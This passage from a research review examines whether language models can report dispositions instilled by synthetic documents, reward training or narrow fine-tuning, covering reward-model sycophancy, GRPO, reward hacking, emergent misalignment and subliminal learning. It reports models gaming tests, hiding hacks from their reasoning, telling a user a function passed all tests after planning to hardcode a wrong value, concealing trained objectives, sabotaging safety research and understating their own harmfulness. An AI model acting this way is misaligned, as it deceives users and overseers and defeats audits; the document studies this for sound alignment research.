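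Training on the transcripts might also make the models forget the documents, which would make the documents' effect look too small. The experimenters could check this by asking each model what researchers had found out about PRISM-4, without giving the model that name. If a model could still summarize the articles but correctly described its own behavior when that behavior contradicted them, that would be strong evidence that it wasn't just reciting them. Another version of the experiment could use documents about a different assistant. If the models' self-reports still followed the documents, the documents would have changed the models' view of AI assistants in general.

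### Documents that only imply the disposition

AuditBench's documents state the behavior outright. Documents can instead state facts from which a model has to infer how it would behave, which makes a correct self-report harder to explain by recall alone. Szablewski and colleagues wrote documents closer to this kind, such as advertisements and résumés that incorporate the quirk, but used them to test tools for reading activations. The best-known case with self-reports is the reward-model sycophant, a model that tries to do whatever reward models score highly, whether or not users want it.

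Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* introduced it in 2025. The training first taught the model about errors that reward models supposedly make. AuditBench's prompt for writing documents uses a similar setting as its example, in which Oxford researchers study more than 500 reward models and find that they favor things people don't like, such as chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. The documents describe reward models, so the model has to infer what this implies about itself.

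The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the errors but not others. The model also exploited errors that the training had never rewarded, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors it was trained on. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified the objective.

Shenoy and colleagues tested an open replication built on Llama 3.3 70B. Its makers had trained it with synthetic documents, demonstrations and a round of DPO that discouraged it from disclosing its objective. In its answers to 100 general questions, the model described 2 of its 52 behaviors without the introspection adapter and 16 with it. This is a good result for an adapter that had learned to report only one behavior per model. A second baseline, with the same adapter attached to the original Llama, would make the result more convincing,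 because the adapter's stock answers might match a few of the 52 behaviors.

The model had been trained to show 15 of the 16 behaviors. It had picked up the other one by generalizing, which makes that one the most interesting for the recall objection. If the documents said only that reward models like a certain behavior, the model had to apply this to itself before it could say "I do this". That takes more than repeating a description, but one such report is very little evidence.

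The model never said that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. Perhaps it had no description of this objective for the adapter to bring out, or perhaps the adapter reported only concrete habits because it had been trained on them one at a time. The DPO round may also have worked. The documents themselves may have discouraged the model from mentioning reward models, because AuditBench's example setting includes a fictional follow-up study in which language models never mention them when asked to explain their behavior. The study attributes this partly to the models not knowing the reason and partly to reward models giving very low scores to answers that admit it. A model that had learned this and was trying to score well would avoid the subject.

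The missing objective is therefore weak evidence that models can't report what their documents only imply. Experimenters could train another sycophantic model without the follow-up study or the DPO round and ask it what its habits have in common.

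## Dispositions induced by reinforcement learning

A model trained on documents may report its disposition by recalling them, which a model trained by reward cannot do. In the banned-ingredients study in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, reward-trained models gave the worst self-reports. This fits the idea that self-reports get worse as training becomes less direct, but much of the effect may come from how the study tested the models.

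### How a reward installs a disposition

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes a group of attempts at the same prompt, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward rᵢ. GRPO then works out each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

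Training makes every token of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

In the ingredient study, the model wrote recipes, and the reward was the share of five banned ingredients that a recipe left out. Suppose the model writes eight recipes for one dish. One leaves out all five ingredients (reward 1), six contain one of them (0.8) and one contains two (0.6). The average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +2 for the first recipe, 0 for the next six and −2 for the last. Later in training, seven recipes might leave out all five ingredients while the eighth contains one of them, garlic. The seven then get +0.38 each and the eighth gets −2.65, so training strongly discourages the few recipes that still contain a banned ingredient.

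The model learns nothing from a group of recipes that all earn the same reward. This wasted about 64% of training steps when the study first tried groups of two, and 38–50% with groups of eight.

It is hard to install deference through reinforcement learning in a model that almost never defers. If the model agrees with a false claim 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no agreement to reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) points out that learning also stops at the other extreme, when every attempt in a group earns the reward, because the advantages are then close to zero.

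The model learns from its own attempts, without descriptions from the experimenters or demonstrations from anyone else. The reward is never part of the model's input and only affects how training adjusts the weights. But a model that reasons before answering may produce a description itself. It may write "let's cheat" and then cheat, and if the attempt earns a high reward, training reinforces both the sentence and the cheating. Experimenters who want to induce a disposition without a description of it should search the rewarded attempts for such sentences and keep descriptions out of the prompt. Jose and Stastny's prompt explained two ways to cheat on coding tests, which made the training more direct than reward alone.

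### The ingredient study

The study trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. For the supervised version, the original model wrote recipes for 900 dishes, and a script replaced each banned ingredient with a substitute, such as olive oil for butter. The model was then trained on the edited recipes. The GRPO version was trained on 300 dishes, with eight attempts at each. Neither version's prompts mentioned a restriction.

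The trained models and the original then answered four questions about each of 100 new dishes. The results for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Question | Score | Original | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which ingredients would you use? | Answers with none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Which would a professional chef use? | Answers with at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |
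| Which would a traditional chef use that you would avoid? | Average number of the five named | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| You have been trained to avoid certain ingredients. Which would you not use? | Answers naming at least one of the five | 65% | 19% | 19% |

The author had expected GRPO to preserve more of the ability to report, because the model would have to work out what the reward was for. Instead, the GRPO models named the fewest banned ingredients on the third question. The reason may be that training taught the models to avoid the words in any context. In answering the second question, the trained models often left out the banned ingredients even when describing what a chef would use. This was worse after GRPO, perhaps because the reward depended only on the five ingredients, while the supervised models were also learning to imitate the rest of each recipe.

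The next reward distinguished the two contexts. It was higher when the model left out the banned ingredients in answers about what it would use itself, and when it included them in answers about what a chef would use. Whenever the model got better at one, it got worse at the other, and it ended up using the banned ingredients almost everywhere. Only 3% of its answers to the first question avoided all five. Yet it named an average of 0.76 banned ingredients on the third question, the best score of any model for reporting the restriction. The score therefore seems to measure mainly how readily a model writes the five names.

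### Did the models lose self-knowledge?

The original model had no restriction, so its average of 0.48 banned ingredients per answer can't measure self-knowledge. The question asked what it would avoid, and it came up with something. On the fourth question, 65% of its answers accepted the false premise that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients and named one of the five. Because the original model's reports were hallucinated, the drop after training doesn't show that the models lost an ability to report.

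The maximum score of five is also misleading, because even a model that knew its restriction perfectly would score below five on average. The third question asks about the ingredients a traditional chef would use in a particular dish, and a Scandinavian salmon dish would not normally contain soy sauce.

The fairest comparison is between the two trained versions. The GRPO models named 7 banned ingredients per 100 answers, and the other version named 16. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the GRPO models had learned to avoid the words more strongly, and the two versions also differed in the number of dishes they were trained on and the length of training. A better test would let the model answer without writing the names, for example by choosing a letter from a list of ingredients. If the GRPO models still did worse, their avoidance of the words would be a less likely explanation.

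The paper argues that the models still had access to the restriction because one of them predicted its own behavior well. When asked which ingredients it would use, this model correctly indicated whether each of the five would appear in its recipe 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. However, it left garlic out of only 19% of its recipes. A model that leaves out all five ingredients 90% of the time must leave garlic out at least that often, so this model had not learned the restriction well. The paper doesn't identify the model. Even for a well-trained model, this question would be a weak test of self-report, because it is nearly the same as the first question, which measured the behavior.

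The supervised version with 20 added descriptions of the restriction still failed on the third question, but its result on the fourth was slightly more hopeful, rising from 19% to 43%. The model may have been able to use the added descriptions only when the question mentioned training. This was a single run, though, and all the experiments used one small model and one kind of task. They show that training by reward can make a model worse at naming what it avoids, but they don't establish that reward produces worse self-knowledge in general.

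### Admissions vary between training runs

In the ingredient study, the reward acted on the same words that the model needed for its report. More often, a reward has nothing to do with how a model describes itself. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied how such a reward affects admissions of failure. They started with a small Qwen model that had learned from examples to say when its answer was wrong. They then used GRPO to train it on a puzzle in which it had to combine four numbers to reach a target, and rewarded it only for solving the puzzle.

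The researchers ran this training 20 times, changing only the order of the prompts and the random sampling of responses. The resulting models solved 34–49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another model family, that share ranged from 7% to 90%.

Much smaller changes also had large effects. When the researchers split each batch of training data differently, which changed only the rounding errors in the computation, the share of admitted failures ranged from 19% to 85%. They also restarted training ten times from the same half-trained model, with different random choices each time. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the final models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures, but the spread was usually much smaller.

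GRPO can discourage admissions of failure even if the reward ignores them. If two of eight attempts solve the puzzle, the formula above gives each of the six failures an advantage of −0.58. That advantage applies to every token of a failed attempt, including the honest "this is wrong" at the end. In a pilot test with three pairs of runs, shielding the admissions from this effect raised the share of admitted failures by 19 percentage points on average. But the effect can't be the whole explanation, because half of the 20 original runs ended with more admissions than the starting model.

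Feng and colleagues found the same instability in a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question". When nothing in training determined when to use it, the finished models used it from 0% to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt showed whether to use it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A habit seems more likely to change during training when training doesn't specify when it should appear.

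These figures don't show how much self-reports about dispositions would vary, because they concern admissions about single answers. But most rewards likewise don't specify what a model should say about its dispositions. If experimenters trained only one deferential model by reward and it reported badly, they couldn't tell whether the training method or that particular run was responsible. The ingredient study used three runs per method, which is better than one but still few.

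### The same reward through a prompt or through weights

A model can also pursue a reward without any change to its weights. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compares this approach with changing the weights, on tasks where a model can earn reward through a loophole instead of doing what the designers wanted (reward hacking).

One of their tasks is close to the deference example. A user asks whether a delusion is true, such as whether the new streetlights are there to watch them. Notes on earlier conversations show whether the user trusts AI or is skeptical of it. The model earns reward for agreeing with trusting users and for giving skeptical users a sensible answer. A model that learns this reward perfectly will defer only to the trusting users, who won't check its answers.

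The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning. For the other, they left the weights unchanged and optimized the system prompt with GEPA, in which a stronger model reads some of Qwen's attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the prompt. GEPA keeps the rewrites that raise the reward and builds on them. The optimized prompts often described the loophole explicitly, but the reward-trained model's reasoning rarely explained why it agreed with some users and corrected others. In the other two tasks, prompts from models that hacked frequently also described the loophole more consistently.

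The comparison is somewhat biased toward the prompts. Most GEPA runs included an instruction for the stronger model to look for loopholes, although the prompts seemed more revealing even without it. The researchers also chose loopholes that a model could exploit without reasoning about them first, so the reward-trained models did not need to write them down.

This experiment did not test self-report, since neither version had to describe itself, but it could easily be adapted to do so. The prompted model could find its disposition in its system prompt, while the reward-trained model would have only its weights. If the two were equally deferential, a difference between their self-reports would show how much a written description of the disposition helps a model report it.

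The method could also help experimenters grade the self-reports of reward-trained models, because experimenters don't write these models' dispositions and need another description to compare the reports with. In one variant, Biddulph and Carroll showed the stronger model a reward-trained model's answers and had it write a prompt to help the original Qwen earn the same reward. If that prompt made the original Qwen behave like the reward-trained model, it would be a good description of what the model had learned from the reward. The description could still be incomplete, since on two of the three tasks no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning.

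### Why reasoning about a hack is not a self-report

When a model writes "let's cheat" while working on a task, it is describing what it is about to do. A self-report describes how the model tends to behave, and the model has to give it without seeing the task. A model might do either without doing the other.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two models on coding tasks with many different loopholes, without telling the models about them. Both learned to exploit the loopholes. GPT-OSS 120b usually wrote something like "but we can cheat" before doing so, while Kimi K2.5 never said outright that it was going to cheat. Training reinforced GPT-OSS's descriptions of its own cheating, so it may be able to recall them when asked about itself. If GPT-OSS could report its disposition and Kimi couldn't, that would suggest that reward-trained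 models also rely on recall. Experimenters would have to rule out other differences between the models, including that Kimi learned to hack less well.

A model's reasoning can also omit a hack that the model then uses. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found models that reasoned about an honest solution and then submitted a hack, as described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. This happened more often when training had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty may have kept the reasoning looking normal while the reward changed the final answer, but the researchers compared only two pairs of runs and make no firm claim about the cause.

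An agent's report to its user can also leave out what it reasoned about. In one episode from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash had to write a factorial function, but one of the tests was wrong. It reasoned about returning 100 for the factorial of 5 instead of the correct value, 120. It told the user only that it had implemented the function to satisfy all the tests.

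Other agents are more open about such shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut that inflated their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed that it recognized the problem in every run in which it clearly hacked, for example by naming the shortcut. Kimi K2.5 showed no such awareness in 47% of its 34 hacking runs. These were native tendencies, but they show that models can differ greatly in how openly they discuss the same kind of behavior. To use reasoning as evidence about self-reports, experimenters would have to ask the model about its general tendency in a separate conversation and compare its answer with its reasoning.

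### Direct questions after reward hacking

The best-known study of dispositions caused by reward hacking is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They told models about possible hacks through prompts or synthetic documents, then trained them on coding tasks that Anthropic used in its own reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack and also became broadly misaligned, much as models do after supervised training on insecure code. For example, they cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research.

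The tests included direct questions about the models' goals and values, as well as tasks in which the models could misbehave. Yudelson and Ivanov describe strong and consistent misalignment on all of them. If so, the models' answers were some indication of how the models would act. Replications on other models have found a weaker connection.

Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models. They asked two sets of questions from the original study, and at most 11.5% of any hacking model's answers were misaligned. They also gave the models tasks, including one in which an AI trading assistant learns that its program will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and can invent a violation to frame someone. One model misbehaved in 71% of its attempts at this task, but only 4.4% and 10.5% of its answers to the two sets of questions were misaligned. An auditor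 who relied on the questions would have badly underestimated the risk. The percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because a model could answer a question about its wishes truthfully without revealing what it would do at a trading firm.

Yudelson and Ivanov's models come closer to testing the effect of reward alone, since they were never told about the hacks. Their answers about their goals, values and whether reward hacking is bad showed no sign of misalignment. The models also behaved almost normally on the broader misalignment tests, so this was not a failure of self-report. The researchers think the models learned a collection of coding tricks instead of a general wish to cheat. They suggest that documents about reward hacking might lead a model to see it as a single trait, perhaps that of a malicious character. This would make the disposition easier to name, but also more harmful.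 Their models and tasks differed from Anthropic's in other ways, so the lack of documents may not explain the different results.

Comments on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* add weaker evidence. One quotes OpenAI as finding no misaligned answers to the same kinds of questions in one of its models, although that model rarely hacked successfully. Another says that several unpublished attempts to produce broad misalignment through reward hacking failed. If that is right, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is.

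Jose and Stastny show that a model's opinion of reward hacking can fail to predict how learning to hack will affect its behavior. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then said that hacking was compatible with good behavior, and it spoke more favorably of hacking even when another model argued against it. Next, they used GRPO to teach it to hack. This training raised its misalignment score by 0.134, compared with 0.033 for models that hadn't seen the documents. These figures exclude one test on which the documents alone had greatly raised misalignment.

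These questions were about goals, values and opinions. To test whether a model can report the disposition it learned from the reward, experimenters would need to ask a more specific question, such as "If a test is easy to fool, do you solve the problem or fool the test?"

### Have trained self-reporters been tested on this route?

No one appears to have published a test of a trained self-reporter on a disposition made purely by reinforcement learning. Shenoy and colleagues describe their test models as fundamentally different from the ones their introspection adapter was trained on. The models do differ in many ways, but they still learned their behaviors from conversations, documents or other supervised examples. The closest case is the reward-model sycophant, whose training included a round of preference training to discourage disclosure. Kutsyk and Zieliński's SAR and the adapter of Boëlle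 and colleagues haven't been tested on a purely reinforcement-learned disposition either.

Experimenters could start with Jose and Stastny's set-up. It uses Llama 3.3 70B, as do the main introspection adapter and AuditBench, and its reward-trained models hack in nearly every attempt by the end of training. One of the hacks is hardcoding the answers to tests, which is also one of AuditBench's 14 behaviors. The same adapter could therefore report on nearly the same disposition in models trained on transcripts, on documents and with reward, as long as the experimenters used versions of the AuditBench models that hadn't been trained to hide it.

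The main difficulty is that Jose and Stastny's system prompt describes the hacks. The experimenters should leave it out when they ask for a self-report, after checking that the model still hacks without it. For a baseline, they could use the models that Jose and Stastny trained with the loopholes closed, which didn't learn to hack.

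## Dispositions that arise as side effects of narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning can produce a disposition that the training barely touches on, whereas in reinforcement learning experimenters usually choose a reward that favors the disposition, even though they may never describe it. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training GPT-4o on wrong answers about cars, they asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. Its first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

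If this model reports that it encourages crime, it can't be repeating its training data, which was all about cars. That makes emergent misalignment useful for testing self-reports, because the model couldn't report the disposition just by reciting a description or summarizing its training examples. It might still infer the disposition, since a model that has learned to give bad advice about cars could conclude that it is a bad assistant in general.

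The same researchers also trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it often became misaligned too. Experimenters could therefore produce a similar side effect in one model by training on examples and in another by reinforcement learning, then compare the models' self-reports.

### Checking that the side effect is real

A model that never acquired the broad disposition is right to deny having it, so experimenters have to measure the behavior first, on questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used 44 such questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted something illegal or unethical. They replaced incoherent answers with new ones, and they read a sample of the worst-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned to confirm that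 most of those answers were misaligned.

Experimenters need to give the original model the same test, because a version of GPT-4o without safety training scored 7% before any training on bad advice. They also need a model fine-tuned on a harmless version of the data. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on insecure or secure code and had a judge score how aligned their answers were, from 0 to 100. Insecure code lowered Qwen3's score from 93.1 to 61.0, but secure code also lowered it, to 82.1, so about a third of the fall was not due to security holes. GPT-4.1 showed no such drop after training on secure code.

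Some studies generate ten answers per question and keep only the most harmful, which raises the score as a hit rate does. A model that gives a harmful answer 10% of the time will give at least one in ten attempts on 65% of questions. If that model describes itself as usually harmless, the description is accurate, even though the 65% score suggests otherwise.

Kutsyk and Zieliński made three models that generalized beyond their training data, and checked for the broader behavior before testing their reporter, SAR.

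| Training data | Broader behavior | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| False answers to trivia questions | Misaligned or false answers to other questions | 24.7% of answers misaligned with a system prompt from training, 0.7% without it |
| Recipes, with poisonous ingredients in the fish dishes | Harmful advice on other subjects | 8.8% of answers misaligned when the question involved the sea, 2.9% otherwise |
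| Numbers paired with former German cities, such as Danzig | German nationalism and references to the Nazi era | A keyword score about twice that of the best version trained with a smaller adapter |

Some of this evidence is weak. The false-trivia model hardly misbehaved without the system prompt, yet the researchers asked for its self-reports without one. They also used a judge that scored misalignment, although the self-report they counted as correct was about giving false answers. The keyword score for the German-cities model served only to rank versions of the model, so nobody knows how often the nationalism appears.

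### Self-ratings before and after realignment

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models' self-reports change as the models become misaligned and are then realigned. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then realigned each fine-tuned model by training it on correct answers to the same questions or on secure code. Including the three originals, they had 15 models.

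To measure harmfulness, they put 320 provocative requests to each model, kept the worst of ten answers to each and had GPT-4.1 score it. They also had the models assess themselves in four ways. For harmfulness, each model had to:

- choose between the words "harmless" and "harmful"
- place itself on a scale from 0 to 10
- rate from 1 to 5 how well statements about being harmless described it
- answer an unrelated question under a rule that harmless agents use French and harmful agents use German

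The language task least resembles an ordinary question about the self, because the model never has to describe itself. The researchers averaged the four results to get a self-rating from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and also put measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Stage (average of three model sizes) | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.02 |
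| After false trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The three original models raise this figure because they score near zero on both measures. The correlation calculated from the study's averages is about 0.66 among the 12 fine-tuned models and only about 0.4 among the six realigned models, though six are too few for a good estimate.

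The clearest mismatch is in the realigned trivia models. Training on correct answers cut their self-rated harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The two scales have different units, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.14 doesn't by itself prove that the models understated their harmfulness. Comparisons between models are more informative. The realigned nano model still had a measured harmfulness of 0.60 but rated itself 0.17, while the mini model was equally harmful before realignment and rated itself 0.59. The realigned trivia models also rated themselves less harmful than the realigned code models did, although they were more harmful.

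Using the worst of ten answers may explain part of the mismatch, since a realigned model could improve a lot on average and still occasionally produce a terrible answer. But the training may also have repaired the models' self-descriptions faster than their behavior. If so, a developer who asked a model whether a fix had worked would get false reassurance.

Realignment can also remove the side effect without fully removing the habit that caused it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, but by the end of training this model was more likely to write insecure code than the one realigned with secure code. Such a model could correctly report that it means no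 harm and still need to report that its code is unsafe.

Self-ratings near the middle of the scale are also hard to interpret because random or unclear answers can produce them. Vaugrante and colleagues varied the order of the options and swapped the languages, so a model answering at random would average about 0.5. They also scored unclear answers in the word-choice and language tasks as 0.5. The code models' rise from 0.02 to 0.36 could therefore partly reflect fewer coherent answers, especially as these models often replied with code. Randomness alone can't explain the trivia models' 0.62, which is above the random average.

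Costa and Vicente give more reason for caution about rating scales. They had models answer a moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5 while playing 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose one of the two extremes in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its answers also became less repeatable. After fine-tuning on insecure code, repeated answers differed by at least 4 points for 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning. The model still scored perfectly on a simple lookup task with the same answer format, so it hadn't lost the ability to follow instructions.

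Models may be more consistent when rating themselves than when playing characters, but an average of 0.5 could still come from a model that always calls itself moderately harmful or from one that alternates between "harmless" and "harmful". Researchers can tell these apart only by looking at the individual ratings.

### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, on which Weckauff also worked, used the same ratings and added a more direct question. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then showed each model descriptions of two AI systems and asked which it more closely resembled. For example, one might describe a cautious assistant that challenges stereotypes, and the other an assistant that considers gender equality unnecessary.

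In another task, they showed each model one of its own answers next to an invented answer and asked which it would be more likely to give. They repeated both tasks with Llama 3.1 70B.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen: questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Qwen: chose the misaligned description | Llama: chose the misaligned description | Llama: chose its own harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
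| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% | 41% |

The researchers say that the finance, sports and medical models have a coherent persona, because their self-descriptions match their harmful behavior, and that the code, security and legal models have an inverted persona. Anyone using the two descriptions to screen the Qwen models would have passed the security model, which gave harmful answers to more questions than any other.

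However, "inverted" may be too strong. On the ordinary ratings, where 1 is fully misaligned, Qwen's code, security and legal models rose from 0.04 to between 0.28 and 0.41. GPT-4.1's code models averaged 0.40 on the same scale, and Vaugrante and colleagues counted this as evidence of self-awareness. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A forced choice between two descriptions can make a weak shift in a model's self-image look like a complete denial.

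The choice might be accurate for the code model. It gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65% of questions, which is compatible with only 10% of its answers being harmful, and a model with that rate resembles the aligned assistant more closely. The choice is harder to defend for the security model, which reached 97%. If its attempts at each question were independent, at least about 30% of its answers must have been harmful.

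The task with the model's own answers mostly repeats the question about the two AI systems, with real answers in place of descriptions. The invented answer always had the opposite degree of harm from the model's own, so a model that preferred harmful text would choose all of its own harmful answers and reject all of its harmless ones. Qwen's finance model came close to doing this, choosing its own harmful answers 99% of the time but its own harmless answers no more often than chance.

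To explain the split, the researchers start from the persona selection model, a theory that language models learn to imitate many characters in early training and that later training selects one of them as the assistant. Bad advice would be evidence that the assistant is malicious, and a malicious assistant would give harmful answers and describe itself as malicious. In the code, security and legal models, fine-tuning might have strengthened the traits behind harmful behavior with little effect on the traits behind self-description.

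In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found one direction in the models' activations for harmful behavior and another, nearly perpendicular, for self-assessment. This suggests that behavior and self-description can change separately. But the directions were nearly perpendicular in every model, so the angle between them can't explain why only three models described themselves in ways that didn't match their behavior.

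The split could also have come from how the research teams generated their data, rather than from its subject matter. The finance, sports and medical datasets all came from one research project, while the other three came from work by Owain Evans and his colleagues. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues similarly think their insecure code caused less misalignment than their bad advice because they generated the two differently, not because it was code. Generating all six datasets in the same way would test this explanation.

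Self-ratings can also change when behavior does not. In another experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, then on the finance, sports or medical data. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained on the harmful data alone, but they behaved about as harmfully.

### Broad and narrow reports

A model that acquires a broad disposition as a side effect might report only the narrow habit in its training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński had a judge classify their three models' correct reports as broad or narrow. For the false-trivia model, "I give false information" is broad, while a report that it can claim the moon is made of cheese is narrow.

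The false-trivia model gave correct, broad reports in 420 of 500 answers with SAR and in none with the introspection adapter. SAR also produced about nine times as many broad reports as the adapter on the poisoned-fish model, but the adapter produced more on the German-cities model (37, compared with 13 for SAR).

These counts depend heavily on the judge. When the study's human and AI raters regraded a sample, they agreed with the judge that a report was broad only about 30% of the time (36% for the human raters and 26% for the AI raters). At those rates, the 420 broad reports would fall to between 110 and 150, still far more than the adapter's zero. Regrading reverses the result on German cities, where raters confirmed 11 of 13 sampled reports from SAR as broad but only 3 of 25 from the adapter. That leaves about 11 broad reports for SAR and 4 for the adapter.

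Even a report that everyone agrees is broad may only describe the training data. Every example in the false-trivia set is a false answer, so "I tend to say things that are not true" describes the data and the model equally well. SAR's use of that data could also supply the general concept of falsehood.

Training on German city names makes a harder test because the names contain no nationalism. But the researchers' description of the correct answer includes bringing up German culture, which a model could report without detecting its nationalism. When the researchers translated the change in this model's activations on ordinary prompts into words, the top results included "Germany", "German" and "Deutschland". A report based on that change might identify only Germany as a topic. Experimenters could require reports to mention nationalism or the Nazi era.

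### Does the model know, or is it playing a part?

A model may call itself harmful because it has information about its own behavior, or because it has adopted a villain persona that would produce the same description regardless of what the model actually does.

The best evidence that such a character exists comes from GPT-4o's internal activations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues analyzed them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it. Out of 2.1 million features, the researchers picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after training on bad advice, then strengthened each one to test its effect.

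The feature with the strongest control over misalignment normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other influential features were related to sarcasm.

A correct self-report could therefore arise without the model examining itself. Fine-tuning makes the character more active, and the character both gives harmful advice and describes itself as harmful. This resembles the constant-vector explanation of risk-taking, with a character in place of a single concept. The self-report is still useful to an auditor as long as the same character produces both the report and the behavior. However, behavior and self-description did not match in the realigned nano model and Qwen's security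 model.

When asked what they would do without supervision, Vaugrante and colleagues' trivia models gave some answers that sound like a stock villain's, such as "World Domination" and "To conquer the digital universe". Nobody tested whether the models would pursue such goals if they could, and wrong answers to trivia questions give little reason to expect that they would.

Models also did poorly when asked for specific predictions about themselves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, the Qwen models predicted how harmful a judge would find their answer to a particular question. All of them overestimated the harm of their harmless answers and underestimated the harm of their harmful ones. Showing them the answer first helped only modestly. The finance, sports and medical models readily called themselves misaligned, but they made the same errors as the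 others. Any model that cautiously guessed near the middle of the scale would make these errors, so they are weak evidence against self-knowledge. But the predictions also provide no evidence that the models knew more about themselves than a general label such as "misaligned".

A better test could rely on different data producing different kinds of misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned privacy violations or a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong answers recommended illegal actions less often than models trained on obviously wrong ones. Experimenters could ask each model which of these behaviors it shows and run the swapped-models check on the answers. A model playing a generic villain would claim all of them, so its answers would fit the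 other models just as well.

Experimenters could also vary the share of bad examples in the training data. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, but behavioral tests found no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. If a model already called itself harmful at 5%, its report would reflect the persona rather than the measured behavior. An auditor might find this early warning useful, but a score that compares reports with behavior would count it as a hallucination.

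### Preferences passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a disposition from training data that seem unrelated to the disposition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered this. A teacher model with a preference for a particular animal generated data, the researchers removed every explicit reference to the animal, and a student model trained on the remaining data still acquired the preference.

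Tang and colleagues studied the effect mainly in Pythia-160M, a very small model. They trained students on number sequences generated by the teachers, and control students on numbers from a model with no added preference. When the teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students gave the animal's name a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their early training data in a different order, only 19% of students exceeded every control, typically by less than 1 percentage point.

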